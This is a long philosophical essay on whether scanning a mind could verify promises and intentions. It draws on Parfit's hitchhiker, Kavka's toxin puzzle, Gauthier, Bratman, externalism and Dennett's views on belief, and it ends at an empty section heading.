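# Mind-scanning as a way to verify commitments, and what it implies for personal identity

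## What mind-scanning is and what it is meant to verify

In philosophy and futurist writing, mind-scanning means measuring the inner workings of a mind, rather than relying on its words or actions, to learn what it thinks, wants or will do. Writers have proposed using it to verify commitments by checking whether someone will keep a promise. The subject draws on bargaining theory and the philosophy of promising. It also bears on the debate about personal identity, because a detailed enough scan might produce a copy of the person.

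The underlying problem predates mind-scanning. People often gain by being believed now and will gain again later by breaking their word. David Hume, in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by helping each other, but the farmer whose corn ripens first will have no selfish reason to return the favour once his own harvest is in. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, and both lose their crops. Promises invite this problem more than threats do, because a threat has to be carried out only if it fails to change the other side's behaviour. *Credible Commitments*, a text on bargaining between states, points out that a promise has to be kept when it succeeds, and by then its maker already has what he wanted.

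### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard example comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and offers her a large reward for a ride home, payable on arrival. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", Parfit's term for someone who never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he will not pay. The driver can tell, so he spends the night in the desert.

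Decision theorists now call the case Parfit's hitchhiker. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets the payment at $1,000, treats being left in the desert as equivalent to the traveller losing $1,000,000, and has the driver detect lies with 99% accuracy. It gives no figure for the driver's costs, so suppose the ride costs her $100 in fuel and time. If she drives on without him, she gains nothing and he loses the equivalent of $1,000,000. If she takes him and he pays, she gains $900 and he loses $1,000. If she takes him and he does not pay, she loses $100 and he loses nothing.

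Once in town, the traveller chooses between losing $1,000 and losing nothing, and a purely selfish traveller keeps his money. The driver foresees this. She would lose $100 by helping him and nothing by driving on, so she drives on. The traveller ends up $999,000 worse off than if he had made and kept a promise to pay, and the driver ends up $900 worse off.

Parfit argues that the traveller cannot simply decide, while in the desert, to pay. The traveller knows that he never does what is worse for him, so he knows that he will not pay, and a person cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. He would need to be a different sort of person, one who tends to keep promises even at a loss.

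The ride is worth giving if the probability that the traveller will pay is above one in ten, because the driver's expected gain is $1,000 times that probability, minus $100. His promise doesn't change that probability. Travellers say "I will pay" whether or not they will, since anyone can say it and staying silent would be ruinous. If fewer than one traveller in ten pays, a driver who has only their word to go on should leave them all behind.

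Suppose the driver has a detector that is right 99 times in 100 about payers and cheats alike. A payer is then 99 times as likely to pass as a cheat, so the driver profits by taking everyone who passes as long as payers make up more than roughly one in 900 of the travellers she meets. Honest travellers should welcome the detector too. If the driver acts on its reading, a traveller who would pay faces an expected loss of $10,990 (a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000), compared with $990,000 for one who would cheat.

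Whether paying in town is *rational* is a separate and disputed question. On the self-interest theory that Parfit examines, the traveller has most reason to make himself trustworthy if he can, but paying is still irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that distinction and hold that the rational agent pays. The driver doesn't need to settle the dispute, because she only wants to know what this traveller will do.

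### What people use instead

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) describes how people manage without scanners in ordinary life. The most common device is reputation. Hume thought that saying "I promise" subjects the speaker to the penalty of never being trusted again if they break their word, and Schelling likewise holds that people keep many agreements only because cheating would destroy future opportunities worth more than the immediate gain. When the parties have too few future dealings for this to work, they can sometimes create more by dividing the agreement into steps. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided that the other does. Each may be tempted to let the other go first and then keep the money. If they split the gift into many small instalments, neither ever has more than one instalment at risk.

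Contracts work differently, by letting the other party sue if a promise is broken. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges, since lenders have more reason to lend to a company they can sue. Another method is to give hostages, as rulers in earlier ages did, or some modern equivalent. Schelling's example is a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to release his prisoner. The prisoner would promise silence, but neither of them can make the promise binding. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, commit such an act in front of his captor.

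These devices leave the promiser's motives alone and add a penalty for breaking the promise. They therefore need a court, an audience, future dealings or an asset to pledge, none of which is available in the desert. They also work only if somebody can detect a breach. Schelling mentions the voter who sells his vote in a secret ballot and the country that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible". Nobody can check compliance in such cases, so the parties use an observable substitute, for example by paying the voter only if the candidate wins. A mind scan is attractive because it might provide verification, meaning evidence of an agent's commitment that does not rest on the agent's word, even where no penalty applies and no one can observe the performance.

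### What a scan would look for

"Scanning" can refer to two different procedures. A reading scan interprets measured internal states directly, for instance as an intention or a lie, rather than relying on outward signs such as a blush. A copying scan records a mind in enough detail to build a working duplicate of it. An emulation is a duplicate in the form of a computer model that behaves as a particular brain would. The original is the person who was scanned, and the copy is the duplicate. In principle, someone could make a copy without being able to interpret any of its thoughts, and then find out what it would do by watching it.

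A reading scan could look for an intention or a disposition, which are easy to confuse. An intention is a settled plan to act, such as a woman's plan to keep her dentist appointment on Tuesday. Her wish that she went more often is not an intention, nor is her prediction that she will oversleep. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. A man who always hands back the extra when a cashier gives him too much change is disposed to do so even on days when every cashier counts correctly, and even while he is asleep. The border between the two is contested. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, treats intentions as a kind of disposition based on the agent's reasons for acting.

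A motive is what moves a person to act. One person may return a lost wallet in hope of a reward, and another out of sympathy for the owner. Someone deciding which of them to trust with a larger sum would like to know their motives. Parfit uses the word more broadly, to include both desires and dispositions.

"Commitment" has two senses. It can mean being resolved to do something, or it can mean the obligation that a promise creates. A smoker who has privately decided to quit is committed in the first sense but owes nothing to anyone. A man who promised to help a friend move house on Saturday still owes the help even if he has lost all enthusiasm by then. Hume argued that a resolution alone never imposes an obligation, and that a man who gives his word while secretly intending not to keep it is still bound. He also claimed that people who had never lived in society could not make promises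 to one another even if they could perceive each other's thoughts directly, because promising depends on a shared convention. If he is right, a scan could detect resolve or its absence, but it could not detect the obligation, which does not exist within any one person's mind.

### Three questions that often run together

Someone who proposes to verify a promise by scanning the agent who made it might want to know whether the agent is sincere now, whether it will do what it says, or whether whoever acts later will be the same agent that was scanned.

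People sometimes break commitments they sincerely meant to keep, and sometimes keep ones they planned to break. A smoker may mean her New Year's resolution and still light a cigarette in February, and a perfect lie detector would have passed her. It would have failed a traveller who, stranded in the desert, promises to pay his rescuer while planning to cheat her, even though he may find at the cash machine that he cannot do it to the woman who saved his life.

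The hitchhiker story hides this gap by assuming that travellers know themselves well. Parfit supposes that the traveller knows his own character and would not believe himself trustworthy unless he were. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly assume that their agents are clever enough to know what they would do on reaching the city. With such self-knowledge, detecting lies amounts to detecting future conduct. Without it, the two can differ a good deal. Suppose that a third of sincere travellers back out in town. A driver can then expect about $667 from each traveller the detector passes. She should stop if her costs are $100, but not if they are $800, however good the detector is at spotting lies.

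The question of who will be there to act hardly arises on a one-hour drive. It matters more for a thirty-year loan, because the borrower's motives may change until the original scan no longer describes them (value drift). It becomes pressing if the borrower has since been copied into two people. The answer depends partly on how much the borrower has changed, which is a factual matter, and partly on what makes someone the same person over time. Philosophers who base identity on the body will answer the second part differently from those who base it on memory and character. Even a scan that proved what the borrower intended on the day of signing would not settle either part.

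### Where the idea comes from

Hume imagined people who could see into each other's minds, an early version of the idea, though he raised it in order to dismiss it. The machine itself appears in Kavka's paper, where a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink an unpleasant toxin the next day. A "mind-reading" brain scanner determines whether the person has that intention. The scanner only has to establish a fact about the present, and the billionaire does not care whether the person goes on to drink. Parfit's driver, who appeared a year later, has no machine and wants to know about the future.

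Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, hoped that a combination of psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software would show where an emulation's loyalties lay. Copies of a mind that had passed could then work together without courts supervising them, and joint teams of such copies could police treaties between states that distrust each other. In *The Age of Em*, which imagines an economy of emulations, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expected them to be able to read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. He also thought stored copies of a mind from earlier dates could help a court establish what someone had known and intended.

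In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) extended the hope to artificial minds and to humans altered or examined by biotechnology. They expect that engineering and inspecting motivations will eventually let a principal (the party on whose behalf someone else acts) have agents who reliably share the principal's aims. They also describe "treaty bots", artificial agents that would enforce an agreement between rivals. Both sides might build these bots together so that each could understand how they work. Bostrom and Shulman also expect technology for changing minds to make promises more stable. This goes beyond verification, since it would alter the promiser as well as inspect him. They are more guarded about inspection itself. They write that even if an AI is trustworthy, it would be "nontrivial" for humans to verify this, and harder still to convince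 a wider public that has to rely on the inspectors' word.

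## Whether an intention or a commitment is something a scan could find

The brain scanner in Kavka's toxin puzzle is always right about what someone intends. Kavka thought that a sensible person could not collect the billionaire's money, because she could not form the intention that the scanner is meant to detect.

The billionaire's toxin would make a woman painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If the scanner detects at midnight tonight that she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon, the million dollars reaches her bank account hours before she is due to drink. She can then change her mind and pour the toxin away. The billionaire forbids her to sign a contract that would penalize her heavily for not drinking, hire a hypnotist to implant the intention, or make herself forget the terms.

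He is paying her only to intend to drink, which turns out to be harder than drinking. If he were paying her to drink, there would be no puzzle, since a million dollars is well worth a day's illness.

### Why the intention is out of reach

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, breaks Kavka's argument into steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. By tomorrow afternoon the woman will either have the money or not, and nothing she does then can change it.
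2. So she will have no good reason to drink the toxin.
3. She will have a substantial reason not to drink it, namely the pain.
4. She can see all of this tonight.
5. Nobody can intend to do something that she believes she will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
6. So she cannot form the intention tonight, and she cannot win the money.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth step. Kavka supported it by comparing intention with belief. A man offered a million dollars to believe that Paris is in Spain could not do it, because his beliefs depend on his evidence. Kavka thought that intentions similarly depend on reasons for acting. The million dollars gives the woman a reason to *have* the intention, but no reason to drink. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely agree that ordinary rational people could not form the intention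 just by deciding to, although David Gauthier and Edward McClennen dissent.

A less accurate scanner would not help her much. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, supposes that the illness is as bad as losing $100,000, and that the scanner is right about 90% of people who state their intentions truthfully and 80% of people who lie about them. If she intends to drink, says so and does it, she can expect $800,000, which is a 90% chance of the million minus the cost of being ill. If she only pretends to intend it, she can expect $200,000, because the scanner misses one lie in five. With these stakes, intending to drink would be the better bet even if the scanner were right only 56% of the time. But knowing that the intention would pay better doesn't enable her to form it, as Wapner concedes, so she can only lie and hope the scanner misses it.

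At midnight, a perfect scanner would find that she badly wants the money, wishes she intended to drink, and expects to pour the toxin away, so it would correctly report that she doesn't intend to drink. But the billionaire might still end up paying people who had misunderstood their situation. In the blog post *Kavka's toxin puzzle*, Somers (2010) imagines someone who convinces himself that the billionaire is lying and will force him to drink. He panics, then resigns himself to a day of pain. His intention is real, but he will lose it when he learns that he is free to go. Anyone who scans borrowers should worry about this case, because a borrower may sincerely intend to repay only because she hasn't noticed how easy it will be to default.

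In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele (1992) argues that the lack of a reason to drink is only an indirect obstacle to intending to drink. He imagines a man called Ted, who has been made by an evil genius to drink any non-fatal liquid toxin that comes near him, in his sleep if necessary. Ted will drink the billionaire's toxin whatever he decides, so he might as well decide to drink it and collect the million. He still has no reason to drink, but nothing stops him from intending to. Mele argues that other people can't form the intention because, seeing no reason to drink, they are convinced that they won't even try. He admits that the case is highly contrived. If he is right, a scan for intentions would have to take account of what people expect themselves to do, as well as the reasons they see for doing it.

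The puzzle matters for promises because a promiser may foresee having no reason to keep the promise. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) adapts Hume's story of the two farmers. A farmer wants his neighbour's help with his harvest next week and offers to help with hers a week later. He plans to sell up after that and retire to Florida, where nobody will know or care what he did, and he has no particular feeling for his neighbour. If Kavka is right, this farmer cannot promise sincerely, because he foresees having no reason to help once his own crops are in.

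If a scan did find that he intended to help, the likely explanation would be either that he expects to have a lasting reason to help, such as caring about his word more than he lets on, or that he hasn't thought ahead. His neighbour should trust him far more in the first case, so she needs to know what the intention is based on.

### Gauthier on plans that were worth adopting

Gauthier thinks that the farmer *can* sincerely assure his neighbour of his help, and that it would be rational for him to give it. The farmer wants his life to go as well as possible. If he judges every act only by its consequences, he cannot give a sincere assurance, so he harvests alone and does worse. Gauthier concludes that this way of deciding is wrong, and that a rational one makes the person's life go best overall, counting the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it leads to. The farmer gets help with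 his harvest if he is someone who sticks to worthwhile bargains even after the other side has done its part.

By the same reasoning, the woman should drink the toxin. Gauthier points out that she would happily spend the night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into her mouth in the morning, if the billionaire accepted that as proof of her intention. He argues that if this would be rational, it must also be rational to decide to drink the toxin and then drink it, which would get her the same million and let her sleep better.

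Gauthier thinks that when the time comes to keep an assurance, people should consider whether keeping it would leave them worse off than if they had never given it. Suppose a man offers $100 for something worth at least that much to him, and then realises that the seller would have taken $50. He bargained badly, but he is no worse off than if he had made no offer, so he should pay. Now suppose he promises to meet a friend come what may, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. Keeping that promise would leave him worse off than if he had said nothing, so Gauthier thinks he can rationally break it.

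This exception can cause trouble even between people who read each other perfectly. In one of Gauthier's examples, a farmer's welfare is 5 if he gets no help and 8 if he and his neighbour help each other. But there is a one-in-five chance that circumstances will change, and returning her help would then reduce his welfare to 0. Assuring her that he will return it looks worthwhile in advance, with an expected value of 6.4. If circumstances do change, however, keeping the assurance would leave him worse off than if he had never given it, so he would break it. He can therefore sincerely intend only to help *if things go well*. His neighbour gets 9 if she doesn't help him, 10 if they help each other, and 0 if she helps and he doesn't. His conditional assurance is worth only 8 to her, so she refuses.

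Gauthier's solution is for the farmer to adopt a general policy of keeping all such bargains, including the unlucky ones. If he makes many of these bargains, he may do better with this policy than with none. He could then sincerely give an unconditional assurance. But he would have no reason to stick to the policy if a single loss were large enough to wipe out everything he could hope to gain from it.

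Levy objects that a good reason for forming an intention is not automatically a good reason for carrying it out. Normally an intention is rational because the intended act is rational, but Gauthier treats the act as rational because the intention was. By the afternoon the woman has her million either way, and drinking would only add a day of pain. Levy also thinks Gauthier has not ruled out "rational irrationality", in which a person benefits from becoming someone who will later act irrationally.

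Parfit (2001) gives a more violent example against a view Gauthier once held. A man has made himself into someone who ignores threats, so that people who know this about him have little to gain by threatening him. Then someone, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless the man hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's earlier view, it would be rational for the man to refuse, even though he knows that they will both die. Gauthier later held that it is rational to act on a disposition only if there is reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better.

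The revision deals with the coconut, but not with Levy's objection, which applies even when the plan has worked perfectly. That objection seems right about the toxin, but Gauthier shows that someone who really made decisions his way could form the intention to drink it, pass the scan and then drink it.

### Bratman on when to reconsider

In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), Michael Bratman observes that people make decisions in advance so that they can organise their own activities and coordinate with others. They couldn't do this if they reopened every decision whenever they felt like it. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he argues that intentions should therefore resist reconsideration, often through habit rather than conscious thought. For example, a man who has told his sister that he will collect her from the airport doesn't usually reconsider when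 it is time to leave.

People who reconsider a plan need some way to decide whether to carry on with it. *Strength of Will*, a set of lecture notes by Holton (2009), describes two approaches that Bratman rejects. On the "sophisticated" approach, people should do whatever they prefer when the time comes, so the dieter gives in when the cake arrives. On the "resolute" approach, they should follow the preferences they had when they made the plan. Holton worries that this makes a person too much like a machine locked into its instructions. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, reports a similar complaint from Bratman, that resolution leaves people unable to respond when they come to see their options differently.

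Bratman instead proposes a "no-regret" condition. Sticking with a plan despite a temptation is rational only if the person would be glad at the end to have stuck with it, and would regret having given up. The dieter may well meet this condition, but the woman with the toxin doesn't, because if she pours it away she will have the million without getting ill. Bratman also holds that people shouldn't form an intention if they already believe they ought to abandon it when the time comes. He therefore agrees with Kavka that the woman cannot rationally intend to drink.

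Whether the farmer meets the condition depends on how he would feel about leaving without helping. If he would sit in Florida thinking happily about the work he avoided, he fails it too, and his neighbour shouldn't expect a sincere assurance. If he would be ashamed of himself, he can sincerely intend to help and has good reason to do so, even if he would rather leave early when the day comes.

Holton is not convinced that regret is the right test. He imagines Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara and vows undying commitment to whichever of them he is with. It would clearly be rational for Yuri to choose one of them and stick to his choice. But if he is easily contented he won't regret any outcome, and if he is naturally discontented he will regret them all, so he fails the condition either way. If Yuri were scanned on Monday, when he is with Tonia, the scan would accurately detect a sincere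 intention to spend his life with her. A scan on Tuesday, when he is with Lara, would just as accurately detect the same intention towards her, so neither woman should rely on the result.

### Intending to do something and predicting it

An intention differs from a prediction about oneself, and people usually arrive at the two in different ways. When asked "Are you coming on Friday?", people think about whether to come, not about how often they have turned up before. Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), argues that this difference is central to self-knowledge. Someone who only forecasts her own actions is looking at herself as a spectator would, when she is the one who has to decide.

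Suppose a smoker promises her husband that she will give up for good, although three-quarters of people like her start again within a year. She means what she says, but it isn't obvious that she is entitled to say it. Berislav Marušić defends such promises in *Evidence and Agency* (2015). He argues that if it is up to her whether she smokes, she can settle the matter by deciding, and her reasons for giving up can justify her belief that she will succeed. An observer with the same evidence might reasonably expect her to fail. Marušić's defence doesn't extend to things outside her control, such as winning the lottery.

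Suppose that a scan raises the estimated chance that she will keep her word from 25% to 60%. That would be an impressive result, because the scan must have found something that is four and a half times as common among people who succeed as among those who fail.

A figure like this may be all that matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a promise. If a driver knew that the hitchhiker in the desert had a 60% chance of paying his $1,000, she could work out her expected return without knowing what he intends. She could expect to gain $500 by taking him if her costs were $100, and to lose $200 if they were $800.

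The smoker cannot use the figure in the same way. If she told her husband, "I promise that there's a 60% chance I'll give up", she would be giving him a forecast, which could be accurate even if she smoked the next morning. Whether she can still sincerely promise to give up depends on what an intention requires. Mele mentions a proposal that people cannot intend to do something if they believe they probably won't do it. If she believed the scan, she would meet that condition at 60% but not at 40%. Mele himself requires only that she isn't convinced she won't even try, and she could meet that condition even at 10%. Gauthier sets a stricter condition, that anyone who gives a sincere assurance must believe she will honour it. A 40% chance of failure seems too high for that, unless Marušić is right that she can base that belief on her decision to give up.

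His answer works best if she would fail through choices she could make differently. If the scan predicts that she will accept cigarettes at parties, she can refuse them or stay at home, and it would be evasive to treat the prediction as something she can't control. But if the scan has found a craving she will be unable to resist, quitting smoking isn't entirely up to her, and she might do better to promise to see a doctor. The 60% figure doesn't show which of these is true.

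A 60% chance of paying doesn't even show that she is sincere, because the traveller who plans to cheat his rescuer but may lose his nerve at the cash machine could have the same chance.

### Resolve and obligation

All of this concerns commitment as resolve. A promise also creates an obligation. Gauthier deliberately avoids that subject by writing about "assurances", which are stronger than statements of intention but lack the moral weight of promises.

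Hume's view that an insincere promise still binds is hard to reject. Suppose a man borrows $500 from a colleague and promises to repay her on Friday, though he plans to keep the money. If insincere promises didn't bind, he could escape the debt by having a scan prove that he never intended to repay it.

The scan might also find that he remembers making the promise. Like a diary entry, that memory would be good evidence of a debt, but he might be remembering a conversation that never took place, or he might have repaid her and forgotten. Whether he owes her money depends on what happened between them, which a scan of his mind alone cannot establish.

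A forgotten promise leaves even less to find. Suppose a woman promises in March to water her neighbour's plants while he is away in August, but by August she has forgotten. A scan would find no intention to water them, and perhaps no memory of the conversation. When he comes home to dead plants, he can still reasonably complain that she broke her promise. Forgetting may make her less blameworthy, but only he could release her from the promise.

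A man who privately resolves to learn Spanish owes nothing to anyone else, however much resolve a scan finds. He may seem, though, to break a promise to himself if he gives up. One argument for drinking the toxin similarly holds that in forming the intention, the woman promised herself she would drink, and now she has to keep her word. Levy rejects this. He argues that a promise made to oneself only to get rich creates no moral obligation, and that the pain outweighs any practical reason it gives her to drink. But he thinks a promise to oneself can be morally binding if its purpose is to become a better person. If so, such a promise might be an exception to the rule that a scan of one person cannot reveal an obligation, since the same person makes and receives the promise.

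### What a perfect scan could report

Suppose the farmer's neighbour could have him scanned before deciding whether to help. She could learn from a perfect scan whether he intends to return the favour. How much more she would need to know depends on which account of intention is right.

If Kavka is right, she should ask what reasons the farmer expects to have after his own harvest. The scan could show whether he has thought about Florida and still sees a reason to help. It couldn't guarantee that he will still have that reason later, because he may be wrong about what he will care about in a week.

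On Gauthier's account, she needs to know how he makes decisions and what would make him regard the bargain as a mistake. A scan could reveal both. It could show, for example, that he will help unless the burden of helping outweighs what he gained from her work. But a scan of his mind couldn't show whether the weather will worsen and make the burden that great.

If she followed Bratman's account, she would look at how easily the farmer reopens settled questions and how he would feel if he left without helping. A scan could reveal his present habits and what he expects to regret. But if he has never let anyone down in this way, he could be sincerely mistaken about how he would feel.

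None of these reports would tell her whether he *owes* her any help, which depends on whether he has given her his word.

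## Whether what is inside the head settles what a person means and will do

A perfect scan could reveal the farmer's intentions to his neighbour only if something in the farmer's brain determines what they are. As the philosopher Dennett explains in *True Believers* (1981), it is natural to think that a woman either believes there is milk in the fridge or doesn't, and that if she does, this is an objective fact about her that must come down to her brain being in some physical state. On this view, a good enough physiologist could find out what she believes even if she kept silent or lied.

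Applied to promises, the argument for scanning runs as follows:

1. A person's mental states depend wholly on the physical state of her brain, so two people with exactly similar brains would have the same beliefs, wishes and intentions.
2. A detailed enough scan captures the physical state of her brain.
3. So the scan contains everything needed to know what she believes, wants and intends.
4. What she will do depends on what she believes, wants and intends.
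5. So the scan contains everything needed to know what she will do.

Philosophers call the dependence in the first premise supervenience. The mind supervenes on the brain if two people could not differ mentally without their brains also differing. Even if engineers one day make the second premise true, the rest of the argument is still open to doubt, starting with the claim that identical brains have identical thoughts.

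### Thoughts about things outside the head

In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound that looks and tastes like H2O. The locals call it "water". Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, tells the story with two men, Wayne on Earth and Dwayne on Twin Earth, who are identical molecule for molecule, ignoring the different liquids in their bodies. When Wayne thinks that water is good to drink, he is thinking about H2O. Dwayne has never come across H2O, so his matching thought is about the other liquid.

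Tyler Burge made a similar argument about language in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). A man who has had arthritis for years fears that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis affects only the joints. The man accepts the correction, which suggests that he was thinking about arthritis all along and had a false belief about it. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and private history, in a community that uses the word "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. There his belief would be true, but it wouldn't be about arthritis.

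If these verdicts are right, the first premise is false, because some thoughts depend on the thinker's surroundings as well as her brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* calls this view externalism.

Externalism matters to promises because people usually make them to, or about, someone in particular. Suppose a bodyguard, Ruth, has promised to protect a judge, Helen. Kidnappers take Helen and leave in her place a double whom nobody could tell from her. Ruth stands guard the next morning. Her brain hasn't changed, and she is still loyal to Helen. Now suppose a second bodyguard has a brain that exactly matches Ruth's, but she made her promise to the double and has always worked for her. She is loyal to the double. Scans of the two bodyguards would be identical, so neither scan could show which woman the bodyguard had promised to protect. An investigator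 would have to trace whom each bodyguard had met.

The answer may become less clear with time. If Ruth guards the double for ten years and grows fond of her, she may become loyal to the double, or to both women without realising there are two. Her brain will have changed over those years, but it might have changed in exactly the same way if she had spent them with Helen.

Someone who only wants to predict behaviour can reasonably reply that both bodyguards will step between an attacker and the woman who looks like the judge. If they are told that an impostor has taken the judge's place, both will start searching, though only Ruth will have any reason to. They share what philosophers call narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the thinker's body. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, internalists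 typically hold that all content is narrow. But externalists can also accept that it exists and is useful for prediction.

An example from Schwitzgebel helps this reply. Wayne and Dwayne, engineers on large water-treatment projects on different planets, swap planets by teleportation. Wayne's colleagues needn't worry about the project, because Dwayne has the same opinions about how to treat water. Schwitzgebel thinks that whether to say the two men share a belief depends on why someone is asking.

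Narrow content is therefore usually enough for a lender who wants to know whether a borrower will hand over the money, but it isn't enough for Helen. An accurate scan would show that Ruth will defend whoever she takes to be Helen, but Helen would still be in the cellar without a bodyguard. To verify that Ruth will protect Helen herself, somebody would have to check who is sitting in the judge's chair.

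Burge's argument raises a different difficulty, about what a promise requires. Suppose a tenant promises to give a fortnight's notice, wrongly believing that a fortnight is ten days. On Burge's view, he intends to give a fortnight's notice and is mistaken about how long that is. A scan that reported this intention would be accurate, but the landlord would get ten days' notice instead of the fourteen he was entitled to. Narrow content would better predict what the tenant will do, but what he owes depends on the public meaning of "fortnight".

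The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* describes a more radical form of externalism, called "the extended mind", which holds that the things that *carry* thoughts can also lie outside the body. A forgetful man might write all his promises in a notebook and consult it every morning. If the notebook is part of his memory, a scan of his head would miss part of his mind. Even if it isn't, anyone who wants to know what he will do on Thursday should read the notebook.

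### Whether beliefs are stored where a scanner could find them

Even a lender who settled for narrow content might be unable to get it from a scan, because someone has to interpret the record. Interpretation would be easiest if the brain stored beliefs as separate items in a code, like sentences in a book. Dennett's *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975), reprinted in his *Brainstorms* (1981), treats this idea as tempting but probably incoherent.

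His example is Sam, a respected art critic who praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know that they are poor and be helping his son out of love, or love may keep him from seeing their faults. If he does know, he will always deny it, so nothing he says or does will ever settle which it is. Many people still feel that one explanation must be true. A brain scientist might hope to find it by learning how Sam's brain records the beliefs he admits, then using the same code to read the ones he hides. Anyone scanning a promiser would need a similar method, because the intentions that matter are the hidden ones.

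Dennett takes the best case for such a code from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Harman argues that people act on their beliefs and desires, so an adequate psychology needs inner states that represent things, and that where there is representation there is a system of representation, which can be regarded as an inner language. Dennett accepts that the brain represents things, but not that it must do so in a language anyone could learn. He imagines a row of nine light bulbs, whose 512 patterns can stand for the numbers from 0 to 511. If the patterns follow binary notation, someone who has learned the rule can read patterns she has never seen before. If someone pairs patterns with numbers at random, the bulbs carry just as much information, but a person who had learned 500 of the pairs still couldn't match the remaining patterns to their numbers.

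Finding information in a brain doesn't show that the brain uses it, either. Dennett mentions a code in the locust's nervous system that accurately tracks the position of its wings. The insect flies just as well when experimenters replace this signal with random input. So an investigator would have to show that something helps to produce behaviour before calling it a belief or an intention.

Even a legible code might not have a separate entry for each belief. Suppose a surgeon rewires Tom's brain to add the false belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. When a friend asks whether he has any siblings, Tom mentions the brother. When the friend asks for the brother's name, Tom may take it all back in confusion or insist that he is an only child *and* has an older brother. Dennett thinks the surgeon has failed to give him a belief in either case, because a belief has to fit with many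 others. The same seems true of intentions. If a scan found the words "I'll repay her in June" in the brain of a man who had no idea he owed anyone money, they wouldn't amount to an intention to repay.

There are also too many beliefs to store one by one. People who know what salt is also know that it isn't green, that it tastes good on eggs and that a grain of it is smaller than an elephant. Similarly, an honest traveller intends not to pay his rescuer in forged notes, even if he has never thought about it. The brain may store a core of facts as sentences and work out the rest when needed, but the mechanism that does this needs information about which facts to fetch and what follows from them. If the brain stored that information as sentences too, it would need another mechanism to use them, and so on forever. Dennett concludes that the brain must hold at least some of its information in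 a form other than sentences.

Dennett thinks a brain code works better for judgments, the thoughts that occur to someone at a particular moment. People have these one at a time and in definite words, so a brain could store them as sentences without running out of room. But people's judgments can misrepresent their own beliefs. If a scan caught Sam thinking on his deathbed that at least he had fathered a great artist, he might still be deceiving himself. In another example, a "Loyalty Commissar" wants to know whether a man is a true patriot, and a scientist finds the Pledge of Allegiance in his brain, which shows only that he has learned the words. Similarly, finding "I will pay" in a traveller's brain would not show that the traveller will pay.

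A person's words can also be more exact than the thought behind them. In *True Believers*, a customer orders some baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Dennett suggests that people often have to state a more specific desire than they have, and that those who keep their word then acquire an interest in getting exactly what they asked for. The traveller in the desert might mean to reward the driver generously, but have no figure in mind until he hears himself say "$1,000". A scan a minute earlier would correctly have found no intention to pay that sum.

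By the end of his essay on brain writing, Dennett doubts the intuition he started from. If both explanations of Sam's behaviour fit everything Sam does, there may be no fact about which is true.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

For Schwitzgebel, believing that there is beer in the fridge means being disposed to act, feel and think in the ways people associate with that belief, rather than having a particular item stored in the head. A typical believer goes to the fridge when she wants a beer, is surprised if there is none, and infers that there is beer in the house. She needn't have every such disposition, and some exceptions don't count against her having the belief. For example, Joe may know he has beer but never offer it to a guest because he is stingy with it.

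Other people match the pattern only in part. Schwitzgebel describes Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it over lunch with a friend, but she is suspicious when he slouches home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would admit it to her therapist. Calling her 60% confident that he smokes would be wrong, because she is sure of it in some situations and sure of the opposite in others. Schwitzgebel says she is in between believing it and not believing it. There is "no internal chalkboard" with the real answer on it, so someone who knew all her dispositions would have nothing left to discover about whether she believes it.

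He suggests that character traits such as reliability work the same way, and resolve may too. Suppose a borrower tells his friends that he will clear his debt by Christmas, and feels sick at the thought of defaulting. But he also books a holiday he can't afford and changes the subject whenever his wife opens a bank statement. A scanner that could only report "resolved" or "not resolved" would misdescribe him. His lender would learn more from a report of when he is likely to save and when he is likely to spend.

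Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* discusses people who sincerely judge that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as if their own were superior. If an employer like this promised to treat all job applicants alike, a scan of her thoughts as she spoke would show that she was sincere, but she would still treat some applicants worse because of their race.

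Not everyone accepts that beliefs are patterns of this kind. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, contrasts Schwitzgebel's "superficial" account with "deep" ones, on which a belief is whatever inner feature *causes* the pattern. If a deep account is right, there may be a hidden fact about what Geraldine believes. But a lender would still mainly want to know the borrower's dispositions, since those affect whether the loan is repaid.

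### Resolve that changes under the scanner

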